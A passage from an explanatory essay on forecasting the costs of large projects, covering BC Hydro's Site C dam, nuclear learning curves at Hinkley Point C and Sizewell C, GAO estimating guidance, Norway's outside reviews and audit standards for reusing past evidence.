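Leaving out one such risk barely changes the P50 or the P90, but leaving out all ten lowers the P90 by more than $2 billion. Site C's risk register eventually listed more than 1,100 active or closed risks. Most were surely small, but a list that long could easily include ten serious ones.

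Any probability for such an event would be speculative, but leaving the event out is also speculative because it assigns a probability of zero. As for the complaint about cost, whether to set aside $3 billion and whether to build are separate decisions. A government can decline to set the money aside and still ask how likely the project is to need it before approving construction.

BC Hydro kept the ground risk itself because transferring it to contractors would have been too expensive. The high price gave BC Hydro some evidence that the risk was large, even though contractors add a margin for taking on risk and their prices would have overstated it somewhat.

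The planners may also have underestimated the probabilities. If each bank had an independent 5% chance of a major problem, the chance of major problems on both was one in 400. It is more likely that the true chances were higher or the risks were linked. Weak layers in the ground caused the trouble on both banks, so a geological model that understated the risk on one bank could easily have understated it on the other.

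By February 2026, BC Hydro had partly changed its position. It told the regulator that extra contingency or a special reserve for unexpected ground conditions might be appropriate on a future dam, though probably not for another pandemic. On major projects it will still set contingency at P50 but add a reserve equal to the gap between P50 and P90. In the example with ten risks, that would provide a little over $2.3 billion. The rule will work only if the planners list the serious risks and give them realistic probabilities, and those judgements went wrong on Site C.

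### The forecast from other dams

BC Hydro could have started from the costs of other dams instead of estimating each probability. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007. On average, the dams cost 96% more than estimated, but the median overrun was 27%. About two in ten cost more than twice their estimates, and one in ten more than three times. Flyvbjerg and Budzier later found the same average overrun across 274 dams, in a report for the public inquiry into the Muskrat Falls dam in Labrador.

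The gap between the average and the median is a sign of a fat tail, meaning extreme overruns are more common than a normal curve would suggest. The two-level model used a normal curve on the logarithmic scale. With a median overrun of 27% and a two-in-ten chance of costs doubling, such a curve would have an average overrun of about 47%, roughly half the dams' actual average. A forecaster who used it for dams would be roughly right about ordinary overruns but would underestimate the worst ones.

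The median overrun gives a P50 of about $11.1 billion for the $8.775 billion budget, and the two-in-ten chance of doubling gives a P80 of about $17.5 billion. A government that budgeted at P50 would still have been almost $5 billion short. Perhaps a quarter of the dams in the sample had overruns worse than Site C's 82%. Anyone who consulted this record in 2014 would have seen that a final cost of $16 billion was quite possible, even though BC Hydro's own accuracy range stopped at $10.1 billion.

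The comparison is inexact because the dam figures are in constant prices and exclude interest, while Site C's budgets include interest and expected inflation. This probably matters little, because the original Site C estimate also included both, and extra interest was a small part of the increase. However, inflation above what planners expected would make Site C's overrun look larger relative to the other dams' overruns.

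Hydropower industry bodies objected that the sample was a small and unrepresentative share of the world's dams, and that the study gave too little attention to benefits. Benefits matter when deciding whether to build a dam, but they don't affect a forecast of its cost. The objection about the sample is more serious, because the uplifts are too high if dams with poor results were more likely to be included. Ansar and colleagues answered a related worry, that old dams are a poor guide to new ones, by reporting that cost forecasts had not improved over the seven decades.

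A BC Hydro manager could also have asked for a narrower class, such as recent dams built by Canadian utilities. That class would have been very small, and its results might not have been reassuring. Muskrat Falls, approved in 2012 at $7.4 billion including financing, eventually cost more than $13 billion, although nobody knew that in 2014.

### Why a larger project tests a builder differently

A clean record on smaller projects is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If each project has an independent 5% chance of disaster, a builder has a 36% chance of completing twenty projects without one. Even after twenty clean projects, a builder can't rule out a risk as high as 14% per project with 95% confidence. Similarly, if two dams in ten double in cost, a builder who has finished three has about an even chance of never having had one double.

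A problem on a large project may also stop all the work that depends on the affected part, whereas a problem on one of twenty separate projects lets the other nineteen continue. At the river diversion, missing a few weeks in autumn delayed part of the project by a year and added $610 million to the budget. A similar delay to a substation might cost a few million dollars.

Larger projects also have more interfaces, the places where one contractor's work depends on another's. Five contractors form ten possible pairs, and twenty form 190. Most pairs never need to deal with each other, but the number that do can grow faster than the number of contractors. BC Hydro awarded more than 2,000 contracts at Site C, though it had put much of the work into a few large packages to reduce interface problems. Important interfaces remained, and the pandemic changed the order of work and led to more claims.

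The project also stretched BC Hydro's staff. BC Hydro acknowledges that in the early years they could not keep up with the number and complexity of contractors' claims. Until 2018 the project kept three separate risk registers in different systems. Its central risk team had only two members until mid-2021, when BC Hydro added four more. Other staff managed individual risks, but the small size of the central team suggests that the utility was slow to adapt an organisation built for smaller projects. Some contractors had similar difficulties. Several had formed consortiums whose members had little experience of working together or in Canada.

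The more familiar parts of Site C did better on schedule. The new substation was ready in October 2020, a month early, and the first of two transmission lines was ready that month, as planned. Crews also completed the second line that month, almost three years early. The six generating units, which depended on the dam, started between eight and ten months late. This is what one would expect if BC Hydro's experience with lines and substations carried over to similar parts of the project. The experience carried over less well to cost, since redesigned towers, extra ground investigations and changes to the substation added $117 million by 2018.

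### The North Coast Transmission Line

When the regulator asked the reason for each lesson from Site C, BC Hydro repeatedly cited the project's size. It said the dam was of "unprecedented size relative to other BC Hydro capital projects" and that the utility's standard training, tools and processes had not been enough. Staff also had to develop changes to risk management during construction. BC Hydro linked both budget increases to the project's size and complexity.

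These answers weaken BC Hydro's best argument for applying its earlier record to Site C, which was that the same organisation would use the same methods. If those methods had to change because the dam was so large, their good results on smaller projects were weak evidence about the dam. Outside assessors had recognised BC Hydro's project management as industry-leading in 2016 and again in 2021, the year of the second budget increase. Those assessments may have been right about the company's usual work without being a good guide to Site C.

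BC Hydro is now applying the lessons to the North Coast Transmission Line, about 450 kilometres of high-voltage line between Prince George and Terrace. It expects the line to exceed its capital plan's other major projects in scope, duration and cost. The utility plans to use the more detailed cost and schedule risk analysis developed at Site C, investigate the ground early, and match the size of the risk team to the project. It will also appoint a commercial manager and a dedicated team for contractors' claims, and combine the contractors' schedules into one.

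These measures address problems that Site C had, and some should transfer well, since claims and stretched staff can affect any large project. Ground investigation should help too, although decades of it at Site C did not prevent the two worst ground problems. BC Hydro reported in February 2026 that it had put 110 of 123 planned actions into practice. Governance was furthest behind, with five of its thirteen actions complete.

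BC Hydro plans to judge the 123 actions together rather than measure the effect of each, looking at planning, decision making, risk management and the share of its projects that finish on time and on budget. That is reasonable, since the actions overlap. But most of the utility's projects are small, and success on those could keep that share high even if the actions did nothing for the largest ones. A more useful test would compare the North Coast line's final cost with the P50 and P90 figures set at its approval, and do the same for each later project of similar size.

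The line's cost forecast has better precedents than Site C's had, because BC Hydro has built several long transmission lines in recent decades. The most similar one in Reid's message is the Northwest Transmission Line, which runs north from the Terrace area through difficult terrain and harsh weather. Reid admitted that BC Hydro had underestimated that project's challenges.

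## Repeated designs and learning from one build to the next

BC Hydro's experience helped most on Site C's power lines and substation, the parts most like its earlier work. Some builders repeat a whole design with many of the same crews and suppliers, and their track records should be even more useful. In factories, repetition usually makes goods cheaper as output grows. It has lowered costs much less consistently for nuclear power stations. Britain is nevertheless relying on repetition at Sizewell C, a station in Suffolk that will probably cost about £40 billion and copies one still under construction in Somerset.

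### Learning curves

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is the general form of this pattern:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how fast costs fall. The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost each time the number of units built doubles, 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%. With a first unit at £10 billion, the second then costs £8 billion, the fourth £6.4 billion and the eighth £5.1 billion. The next 20% fall comes only at the sixteenth unit. A negative learning rate means costs rise with experience.

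| Learning rate | First unit | Second unit | Eighth unit | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £10.0bn | £8.0bn | £5.1bn | £53bn |
| 5% | £10.0bn | £9.5bn | £8.6bn | £73bn |
| −10% | £10.0bn | £11.0bn | £13.3bn | £96bn |

The formula starts from the first unit's actual cost, which may be far above its estimate, as it was for many of the pioneer plants RAND studied. If the first unit costs twice its estimate and the learning rate is 20%, the eighth unit will still cost slightly more than the original estimate for the first.

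### Solar panels and nuclear plants

*A review of learning rates for electricity supply technologies* (Rubin, Azevedo and colleagues, 2015) compared published learning rates. The rates averaged 23% for solar panels and 12% for onshore wind, with wide variation between studies. For nuclear plants, the estimates ranged from negative values to about 6%.

Panel makers also get far more practice. World solar capacity has doubled about twenty times since the mid-1970s, and if each doubling cut the cost by 20%, the total reduction would be 99%. A programme of eight reactors includes only three doublings, so the same learning rate would cut the cost by 49%.

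Practice is only one of the reasons solar panels became cheaper. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes more of the decline to research and, in later years, to larger factories. Total output grew alongside both, so a learning curve fitted to output includes their effects. A reactor builder who uses solar's learning rate is therefore assuming equivalent research effort and economies of scale.

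France built 58 reactors of a few standard types, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler estimated that the real cost per kilowatt had risen roughly threefold, even though these conditions seem ideal for learning. He had no published costs for individual reactors, so he inferred them from the yearly investment of Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility.

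In 2012 the French state auditor published costs for each station, and the rise turned out to be much smaller. In 2010 prices, Fessenheim, the first of the standard stations, had cost about €1.1 million per megawatt, and Civaux, the last, about €1.4 million. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015) and found that costs rose when EDF moved to larger designs but fell as it repeated reactors of the same size and type. The last design shows both effects. Chooz, the first station to use it, cost about €2.1 million per megawatt, and Civaux, the second, cost a third less. Some of that difference may be one-off design work charged to Chooz.

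Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). American costs fell at first and then rose steeply, while South Korean costs declined over several decades. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler disputed this in a 2017 reply, objecting that nobody independent had audited the South Korean figures and that Lovering and colleagues had used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest to pay. The second objection matters because delay is one of the main problems in building reactors. At 7% interest, with spending spread evenly over construction, a plant that takes six years to build costs 23% more than its overnight cost, and one that takes twelve years costs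 54% more. Overnight cost is still a reasonable measure of whether crews use less labour and material on each new plant, but a buyer also has to pay the interest.

The dispute leaves the South Korean decline uncertain, but the French auditor's figures are good evidence that learning is possible. They also suggest that EDF lost some of its savings each time it changed the design.

### The second reactor at Hinkley Point C

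EDF is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset to the European pressurised water reactor (EPR) design. The earlier EPRs at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France each ran more than a decade late and cost about four times their original estimates, according to the National Audit Office's *Sizewell C* (2026). Two EPRs in China were five years late.

Hinkley's design differed from that of these plants because each country had adapted it to its own rules. EDF has cited about 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete than at Flamanville. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) noted that the press increasingly named it as the sole cause of these figures, although EDF had not attributed them to ONR's regulation. When EDF decided to build Hinkley in 2016, it had finished only about 10% of the detailed design.

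The two Hinkley reactors, however, are identical, and EDF has long claimed savings from this. EDF Energy's *Built 25% faster* (2021) announced that workers had made a large steel ring for the second reactor 25% faster than the one for the first. EDF now says that the whole second reactor is progressing 20–30% faster. Construction Enquirer's *Hinkley reactor 2 milestone hit 30% faster than Unit 1* (2026) reports that three major heat exchangers were already in place when crews installed the second reactor's vessel in 2026, compared with none at the same stage of the first. EDF also says that 30% fewer people did 40% more work, which would mean twice as much work per person. One reason is that crews use four times as much precast concrete as on the first reactor.

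These figures come from EDF, which has an interest in showing that repetition works, but they are specific and plausible. Even so, the second reactor took longer than the first to get from the start of construction to its dome. The first was started in December 2018 and took five years. The second was started a year later and took about five and a half, getting its dome in July 2025.

Part of the explanation is that EDF paused work on the second reactor during the pandemic, according to Energy Market Price's (2025) summary of EDF's statement. The 20–30% figure must therefore exclude the pause or be based on the time that particular tasks took. Comparing the reactors "at the same stage" also favours the second, because taking longer to reach a milestone leaves more time to install equipment beforehand.

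EDF's forecasts for the station have meanwhile worsened. The next table gives them in 2015 prices. The last two rows come from BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026), and the rest from World Nuclear News' *EDF revises Hinkley Point C schedule and costs*.

| Date of forecast | Cost of both reactors | First reactor starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £18bn | End of 2025 |
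| January 2021 | £22–23bn | June 2026 |
| May 2022 | £25–26bn | June 2027 |
| January 2024 | £31–34bn | 2029–2031 |
| February 2026 | £35bn | 2030 |

Nuclear Engineering International reports that EDF blames the latest delay to the first reactor on electromechanical work (the installation of pipes, cables and equipment) and warns that a slip to 2031 would add another £1 billion. Most of the savings EDF has described on the second reactor are in steel and concrete. EDF's crews have much less experience of electromechanical work, so those savings are weak evidence of how the second reactor will fare at that stage.

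### Sizewell C as a copy

The company building Sizewell C says about 85% of Hinkley's above-ground design can be used there unchanged. When the government approved Sizewell in July 2025, Hinkley's engineers had completed over 99% of the detailed design for civil works and 85% for mechanical work. The design already satisfies British regulators. Many of Hinkley's suppliers and contractors will work on Sizewell, and the company plans for half the workforce to have Hinkley experience.

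The ground at Sizewell is different from Hinkley's, so Sizewell needs its own excavations, cooling-water tunnels and jetty, as well as 11 kilometres of new railway and 11 kilometres of road. Site-specific work makes up about 15% of the estimate, and the company is least confident in that part. Energy Voice's *Campaigners accuse government of 'lack of transparency' over Sizewell C value* reports that Together Against Sizewell C, a campaign group, considers the site harder to develop than Hinkley.

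The contracts and financing differ too. At Hinkley, EDF agreed a price for the electricity and pays for overruns itself. At Sizewell, EDF owns only 12.5% of the company, the government provides most of the money, and consumers share the cost of overruns through their bills. The main contractors will be paid their actual costs plus a fixed sum for overheads and profit, so their profit margin falls if costs rise. These terms may work better than Hinkley's, but nobody can tell that from Hinkley's record.

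Sizewell's managers expect the plant to cost 22% less than the lowest current estimate for Hinkley. The table below gives that forecast and two thresholds the government uses to set investors' incentives. The learning-rate column treats Hinkley's reactors as the first and second of a series and Sizewell's as the third and fourth. The last column gives the time from the end of groundworks to the first reactor's operation, for which Hinkley's current range is 132 to 144 months.

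| Sizewell outcome | 2024–25 prices | 2015 prices | Saving against Hinkley at £35bn | Implied learning rate | Months to first reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's baseline | £38.2bn | £27.2bn | 22% | 17% | 111 |
| Lower threshold, near P50 | £40.5bn | £28.7bn | 18% | 14% | 114 |
| Higher threshold, near P90 | £47.7bn | £33.8bn | 3% | 3% | 160 |

At the P50 cost, the saving is 18%. The headline 22% is higher mainly because the baseline leaves out £1.6 billion that Sizewell paid Hinkley for information. At the P90 cost, the saving almost disappears, and the first reactor takes longer than Hinkley's. The company's range therefore includes outcomes with very little learning.

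Caroline Botwood, who led the project for the government until it was approved, told MPs that the 22% was not a direct comparison, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The figure also depends on Hinkley's cost, which is still a forecast. If that cost rises by £1 billion while Sizewell's stays the same, the claimed saving grows to 24% without any improvement at Sizewell. Sizewell's baseline is 52% higher than EDF's 2016 estimate of Hinkley's cost.

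Earlier claims differed. A speech published as World Nuclear News' *Speech* put the saving at up to £4 billion, half of it from not repeating the approval of the design. That half is a one-off saving, because a third station would also avoid the approval work but would be no cheaper than the second as a result. A forecaster should therefore not treat it as part of a learning curve.

The best reason to trust Sizewell's estimate more than Hinkley's is the state of its design, since planners can count the concrete and cables in a finished design. Counting them should reduce errors in the estimate even if crews work no faster. But installing mechanical and electrical equipment makes up another 10% of the estimate, and the National Audit Office notes that Hinkley has so far provided limited experience of this work. The company expects to have time to apply Hinkley's lessons before installation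 begins at Sizewell.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (October 2026) judged costs "highly likely" to rise above the baseline and noted that no comparable station had met both its schedule and its budget. The current schedule has Sizewell fully operational in 2039 at the lower threshold and 2043 at the higher one. Sizewell's electricity could cost more than Hinkley's even if the station is cheaper to build. The government estimates that consumers will pay the equivalent of £131 to £155 per megawatt-hour for it, against £129 for Hinkley's, because borrowing now costs more and EDF fixed Hinkley's price before the overruns.

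### Vogtle and a small reactor in Ontario

Vogtle units 3 and 4, in the American state of Georgia, are a finished pair of reactors to compare with Hinkley's. When regulators approved them in 2009, their owners expected to spend about $14 billion and finish in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 at a cost of about $35 billion, including what their designer, Westinghouse, paid to leave the contract after going bankrupt.

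Reported savings on unit 4 range from about 20% to 30%. Yet each reactor took almost ten and a half years from first concrete to commercial operation. Hinkley's second reactor likewise needs less labour but has not gone up faster so far. Crews started unit 4 only eight months after unit 3, so they met many of the same problems at nearly the same time and could not learn from a finished reactor. The two units also shared a site, managers and a workforce, so any division of the cost between them depends partly on accounting choices.

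Builders might learn faster with small reactors, because factories can make a larger share of each one and a given amount of power needs more of them. In May 2025 Ontario approved four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington, using the BWRX-300 design, which nobody had yet finished building. Ontario Power Generation budgeted C$20.9 billion in total, including C$6.1 billion for the first reactor and C$1.6 billion for facilities that all four would share. That leaves C$13.2 billion for the other three, or C$4.4 billion each, 28% less than the first.

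If costs fall along a smooth curve, the budget implies a learning rate of about 19%, close to solar's average and well above the range Rubin and colleagues reported for nuclear plants. Some of the saving could come from design and licensing work that the utility pays for only once. The first reactor is not due to start until about 2030, so Ontario cannot count this planned rate as part of a track record.

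### When experience carries over

Nigel Cann, Sizewell's chief executive, told MPs that first reactors have a very poor record worldwide but fleets have a good one. He cited Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, where the fourth of four South Korean reactors was much quicker and cheaper to build than the first. France's experience also supports him. According to an account in the engineering magazine ENR, median construction time in Europe was seven years and two months during the decades of the main building programmes, and France was slightly faster because it repeated a standard design. But programmes whose early reactors went badly often stopped before they became fleets, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a struggling builder would gain by ordering more.

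A frozen design is the most important condition for learning, because a crew given a new drawing has to solve part of the problem again. A frozen design also lets factories make parts in advance. Cann plans to use about ten times as much precast concrete as on Hinkley's second reactor. That should help if the moulds and lifting methods work, but it greatly changes how crews build, so Hinkley's record covers the finished shape better than the construction method.

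The same people also need to do the work again, because much of what a crew learns is never written down. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* reports that EDF credits the second reactor's progress partly to keeping the same teams. Access to Hinkley's data will help Sizewell, but it cannot replace the experience of a welding crew that has moved to another industry.

Those teams stay together only if the gap between builds is short, although a very short gap leaves no time to learn, as at Vogtle. Hinkley finished its groundworks in June 2019, and Sizewell is expected to reach that point in March 2029. The ten-year gap may suit electricians, who will still be busy at Hinkley in the late 2020s, but it is long for the people who laid the first foundations. Sizewell will also have committed much of its money before anyone has run a Hinkley reactor at full power.

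Stable rules let regulators learn as well. ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026) describes a lengthy formal consent process for the first Hinkley reactor vessel, which was Britain's first in over thirty years. Inspectors relied partly on their confidence from that installation to approve the second much faster, though they still inspected the site's readiness. This use of a track record is well supported because the same organisation was repeating the same operation with the same kind of component. The record would be weaker evidence for a new vessel design or another company.

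### Using another technology's learning rate

A developer that has never completed a unit doesn't know the two numbers used in Wright's law, the first unit's cost and the learning rate. It can estimate the cost and borrow a learning rate, but the errors multiply. Suppose it expects the first unit of a new reactor to cost £2 billion and assumes a 20% learning rate. It would then forecast a cost of £1.02 billion for the eighth. If the first unit costs £4 billion and the learning rate turns out to be 5%, the eighth will cost £3.43 billion, more than three times the forecast.

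Borrowing a learning rate is more defensible for parts of a project than for the whole. If factories make 40% of a reactor by value, the developer might apply a 15% learning rate from similar factory equipment to that part. If work on site does not get cheaper, the eighth reactor will cost about 15% less than the first. Applying the same rate to the whole reactor would predict a 39% fall. The developer still needs evidence that the factory will have enough orders and that the equipment it makes resembles the products on which the rate was measured.

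For the rest, a forecaster should use a range that includes zero and negative learning, because experienced nuclear builders have had both. Two completed units may not narrow that range much. If chance gives each unit's cost a standard deviation of about 15%, the difference between two units has a standard deviation of about 21%, so a 20% saving on the second could easily be luck. A buyer who wants eight reactors can commit to the first two or three and make the rest conditional on what those cost. But waiting for those results may break up the teams and supply chains that make later units cheaper, so the buyer has to weigh that loss against the risk of committing to eight reactors whose costs don't fall.

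## How auditors test a record of past estimates

A buyer who will decide whether to order more reactors based on what the first few cost needs someone to check those costs and whether they apply to the next reactor. Auditors routinely do similar checks. Public auditors examine how governments plan and spend money, including how officials estimate the cost of large projects. Financial auditors check company accounts, which contain many estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid. Both accept past results as evidence but have rules about when old figures still apply.

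### The GAO guide

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes a guide to making good cost estimates. One best practice in its chapter *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* is to base an estimate on "actual experiences from other comparable programs". The chapter *Cost Estimating Methods* explains how to judge which programs are comparable.

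The simplest method is analogy, in which an estimator takes the actual cost of one similar system and adjusts it for the differences. In GAO's example, an existing jet engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust cost $5.2 million, and a new one needs 16,000 pounds. If cost rises in proportion to thrust, the new engine will cost $5.2 million × 16,000/12,000, or $6.9 million. GAO warns that the estimator needs a compelling scientific or engineering reason to assume that cost is proportional to thrust, because an estimator can't tell from a single engine how the two are related.

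The assumption matters more as the new system gets bigger. If cost is proportional to thrust raised to some power between 0.7 and 1.5, the 16,000-pound engine would cost between $6.4 million and $8.0 million, a tolerable range. An engine with ten times the thrust of the old one would cost between $26 million and $164 million.

GAO also expects estimators to explain their adjustments. An estimator who calls a new component 20% more complex has to connect the 20% to something measurable, such as weight or data capacity.

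An estimator with records of many systems can fit an equation to them, as RAND did for pioneer plants. In GAO's example, the cost of setting up a computer site is $82,800 + $26,500 × the number of workstations. The equation comes from 11 data points covering 7 to 47 workstations, and gives $1,142,800 for 40. GAO considers it inappropriate for sites with 2 or 200 workstations, which are outside that range, and points out that it gives a cost of $82,800 for a site with none. By the same rule, nobody should have used an equation fitted to BC Hydro's turbines and power lines to estimate Site C.

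GAO allows estimates for new projects that are "not far outside" the data but gives no formula for how far is too far. When estimators go well beyond the range, it suggests checking the result with experts, although it considers expert opinion too subjective to be the main method. It also recommends testing an equation on data not used to fit it, a test that Merrow and colleagues did not run for the pioneer plants.

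Before making any of these comparisons, estimators have to normalise the data, or put all the figures on the same basis. They convert costs to the prices of one year, using different inflation rates for labour and materials if necessary, and make sure that every project uses the same units and accounting categories. GAO also wants them to find out whether a strike, a hurricane or a major technical problem distorted any of the costs. An estimator who deletes every project that had unusual trouble will be left with a record of how projects go when nothing goes wrong. GAO advises estimators to understand such cases and compare them with other data.

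GAO considers actual costs the best basis for estimating the cost of more units of an item already in production, provided the design and manufacturing process have changed little. GAO also checks whether the work was at least 25% complete before estimators extrapolated from its costs.

### A successor satellite

GAO's main example of using a predecessor badly is a military communications satellite. In 2004, American defence officials had to decide whether to produce the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellite (AEHF), the successor to Milstar. The programme office estimated a cost of about $6 billion, assuming that AEHF would have ten times Milstar's capacity at half the cost and weight. The Cost Analysis Improvement Group independently estimated $8.7 billion.

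The independent analysts forecast the cost of the AEHF satellites from their weight, which they considered the best predictor for satellites of this kind. The weight had more than doubled since the programme began. The Air Force also used weight as a predictor, but replied that the growth was in the satellite's structure, which costs less than its payload. The contractor's data showed that most of the added weight was in the payload. The officials relied on the programme office's estimate anyway.

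The analysts had also found that earlier satellites had become lighter or gained capacity, but not both at once. The programme office could have cited a precedent for each half of its plan, but not for the whole. GAO's account includes the predicted overrun of $2.7 billion but not the final cost, so it doesn't show how accurate the independent estimate was. It does show that the programme office's assumption conflicted with the record.

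### Norway's outside reviews

In Norway, consultants review large state projects before Parliament approves the money. The government introduced these reviews in 2000 after a series of overruns. In *State of Norwegian Projects*, Klakegg (2025) attributes the overruns on road projects mainly to poor planning, local political pressure and decisions based on immature concepts.

*The State project model* (2025), from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, sets out the current rules for most state projects with an expected budget above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. In the first review, called QA1, consultants examine the choice of concept before the government commits to one. The planners must have compared doing nothing with at least two different kinds of solution. In the second review, QA2, consultants examine the management plan and the cost estimate before Parliament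 votes.

For QA2, the agency must supply a complete base estimate, a log of changes to the project, at least two contract strategies and an updated cost-benefit analysis, according to the Concept research programme's *Dagens ordning*. (Concept is a university group that the finance ministry pays to study the scheme.) The reviewers do their own risk analysis and recommend a target for the agency and a total budget.

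Welde (2025) explains in *In search of success* that the target is the P50 and the budget is the P85. Suppose the base estimate is 1.8 billion kroner, the P50 is 2.0 billion and the P85 is 2.2 billion. The project's managers work to 2.0 billion, and the agency or ministry holds the other 200 million. The rules normally subtract a "reduction list" from the budget, made up of items the project could drop if costs rose. If those items are worth 50 million, the budget is 2.15 billion. Welde puts the average price of a QA2 review at €230,000, and the cost of all the reviews at less than 0.2% of project costs.

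The results are good, but overruns were more common than forecast. Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, reports that 111 finished projects came in 5% under budget on average. Of these, 58% exceeded the target, which could be chance. But 27% exceeded the budget, when a sound P85 should be too low only 15% of the time. That excess is almost certainly not chance, because if the P85s were sound and the projects independent, 30 or more of the 111 would exceed them less than one time in 1,000. The reduction lists explain some of the gap because they put budgets slightly below P85.

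Small errors are enough to explain the rest. In Klakegg's figures for an earlier and slightly smaller group, projects cost on average 4.4% more than their targets and 4.8% less than their budgets, which implies that budgets were roughly 10% above targets. If costs follow a normal curve, a 10% gap between the target and the P85 budget implies a standard deviation of about 9%. If the typical project actually cost 2% more than its target and the standard deviation was 12%, about 57% of projects would exceed the target and about a quarter would exceed the budget. The true P85 would then have been about 14% above the target.

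*Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) found that time was harder to control than cost, and that only about a third of the 111 projects met their targets for both. Volden adds that costs often grow before approval, which these figures leave out, and that cost control is getting worse.

The scheme may have reduced overruns partly by encouraging larger estimates. Odeck and Welde compared Norwegian road projects from before and after it began. Overruns fell, but the authorities' own estimates became systematically too high rather than more accurate. The outside consultants' estimates were more accurate than the authorities'.

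Welde describes the reviews as a way to get an outside view. Independent consultants are less likely to share the planners' optimism, but their risk analysis is still an inside view. With more than a hundred outcomes on file, they could also check each budget against the record, for example by asking why a project should need less than 14% above its target. This check would work for projects like those on file, but an unusually large or novel project would need a wider margin, and the record does not show how much wider.

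### Reusing evidence in a financial audit

Company accounts contain estimates that resemble project budgets. For example, a car maker sets aside money for warranty repairs and learns only over the next few years whether it was enough. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, says the auditor's objective is to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" about the risks of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to mislead people who use the accounts. Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or national versions of them. Three of these standards cover most of how an auditor may use evidence from earlier years.

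ISA 540, the auditing standard on accounting estimates, requires auditors to "review the outcome of previous accounting estimates" to help them judge where this year's accounts could be wrong. Suppose the car maker set aside £10 million for repairs in each of three years, and the repairs cost £12 million, £12.5 million and £13 million. If it sets aside £10 million again, the auditor has good reason to examine the method closely.

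Auditors must look for signs of bias in past estimates, even if each estimate seems reasonable on its own. A single miss may be bad luck, just as one overrun can't refute a P95 estimate, but three misses in the same direction are harder to explain that way. The review does not decide what this year's figure should be, and it is not meant to reopen old judgements that were reasonable given what managers knew at the time.

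If the company now launches an electric car with a new type of battery, its record on petrol cars is still evidence about whether its managers estimate honestly and carefully, but it is very weak evidence about how often the batteries will fail.

ISA 315, the auditing standard on identifying risks, requires auditors who want to use what they learned in earlier audits to evaluate whether it "remains relevant and reliable" for the current one. For example, knowing that a company's staff checked warranty claims thoroughly no longer helps if a contractor took over the work in March. De Finetti similarly treated exchangeability as a judgment the forecaster makes about whether past and new cases can be treated alike.

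ISA 330 has the most detailed rules, and they concern controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors. A common control requires a second employee to approve every payment. An auditor who tested this control last year may rely on that test again after establishing that the control has not changed significantly. To establish this, the auditor must ask the managers and also observe the control in use or inspect evidence of it.

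If a change affects the relevance of the old test, the auditor must test the control again in the current audit. If nothing has changed, the auditor must still test it "at least once in every third audit", in the wording reproduced by TaxGuru, an Indian tax and accounting site. Auditors must also test some controls every year rather than leave them all to one audit. A company with three unchanged controls could have one tested each year. If the auditor considers a risk significant, the relevant controls must be tested in the current period.

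The three-year limit is a convention, but it is useful because it catches changes that nobody reported. Auditors must also consider whether an unchanged control has become inadequate because the business changed. For example, a manager who approves ten payments a week may read each one carefully, but sign them without looking after the company triples in size.

BC Hydro's estimating process had this weakness when the utility used it for Site C. An auditor who checked only whether the process had changed would have found nothing wrong.

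AI developers can retest a new model before they release it, but builders can't follow the financial auditors' rules exactly because nobody can build a dam just to test the people who priced it. A utility could get some of the benefit by giving its estimators the original plans of a few dams that other utilities have finished, without the final costs, and asking for a P50 and a P80 for each. The estimators would need to be unfamiliar with the dams, and old plans may be hard to obtain. Still, three or four such tests would cost very little compared with an $8 billion dam, and they would give direct evidence of how well the estimators can price one.

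### True figures that mislead

An auditor can confirm every number in a builder's record and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the builder may have chosen which numbers to include. Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office, partly avoided this problem in *Time consumption and finances in state construction and infrastructure projects* (2025). It examined 120 projects due to finish between 2018 and 2022, with total approved budgets of about 91 billion kroner.

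The auditors compared each project with the schedule and budget first presented to Parliament, and ignored any money Parliament granted later. Builders often use the latest budget instead. BC Hydro, for example, expects to finish Site C within its 2021 budget, which was far above the original one. Revisions are often justified, so an auditor needs to see when each one happened and why. Norway has required large projects to keep a log of changes in scope and cost since 2017, according to the Concept research programme.

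Unfinished projects are harder to account for. Rigsrevisionen had final costs for only 101 of the 120 projects. The other 19 were already late, and 17 of the 18 projects that exceeded their budgets had also finished late. The unfinished projects were therefore more likely than the rest to end up over budget.

Norway's results also cover only finished projects. Welde lists four large projects still under way that are over budget by 19%, 37%, 41% and 84%. Adding them to the 111 finished projects, with each project counted equally, would move the average only from 5% under budget to about 3% under. But by Welde's figures, those four projects together are over budget by roughly €1 billion or more.

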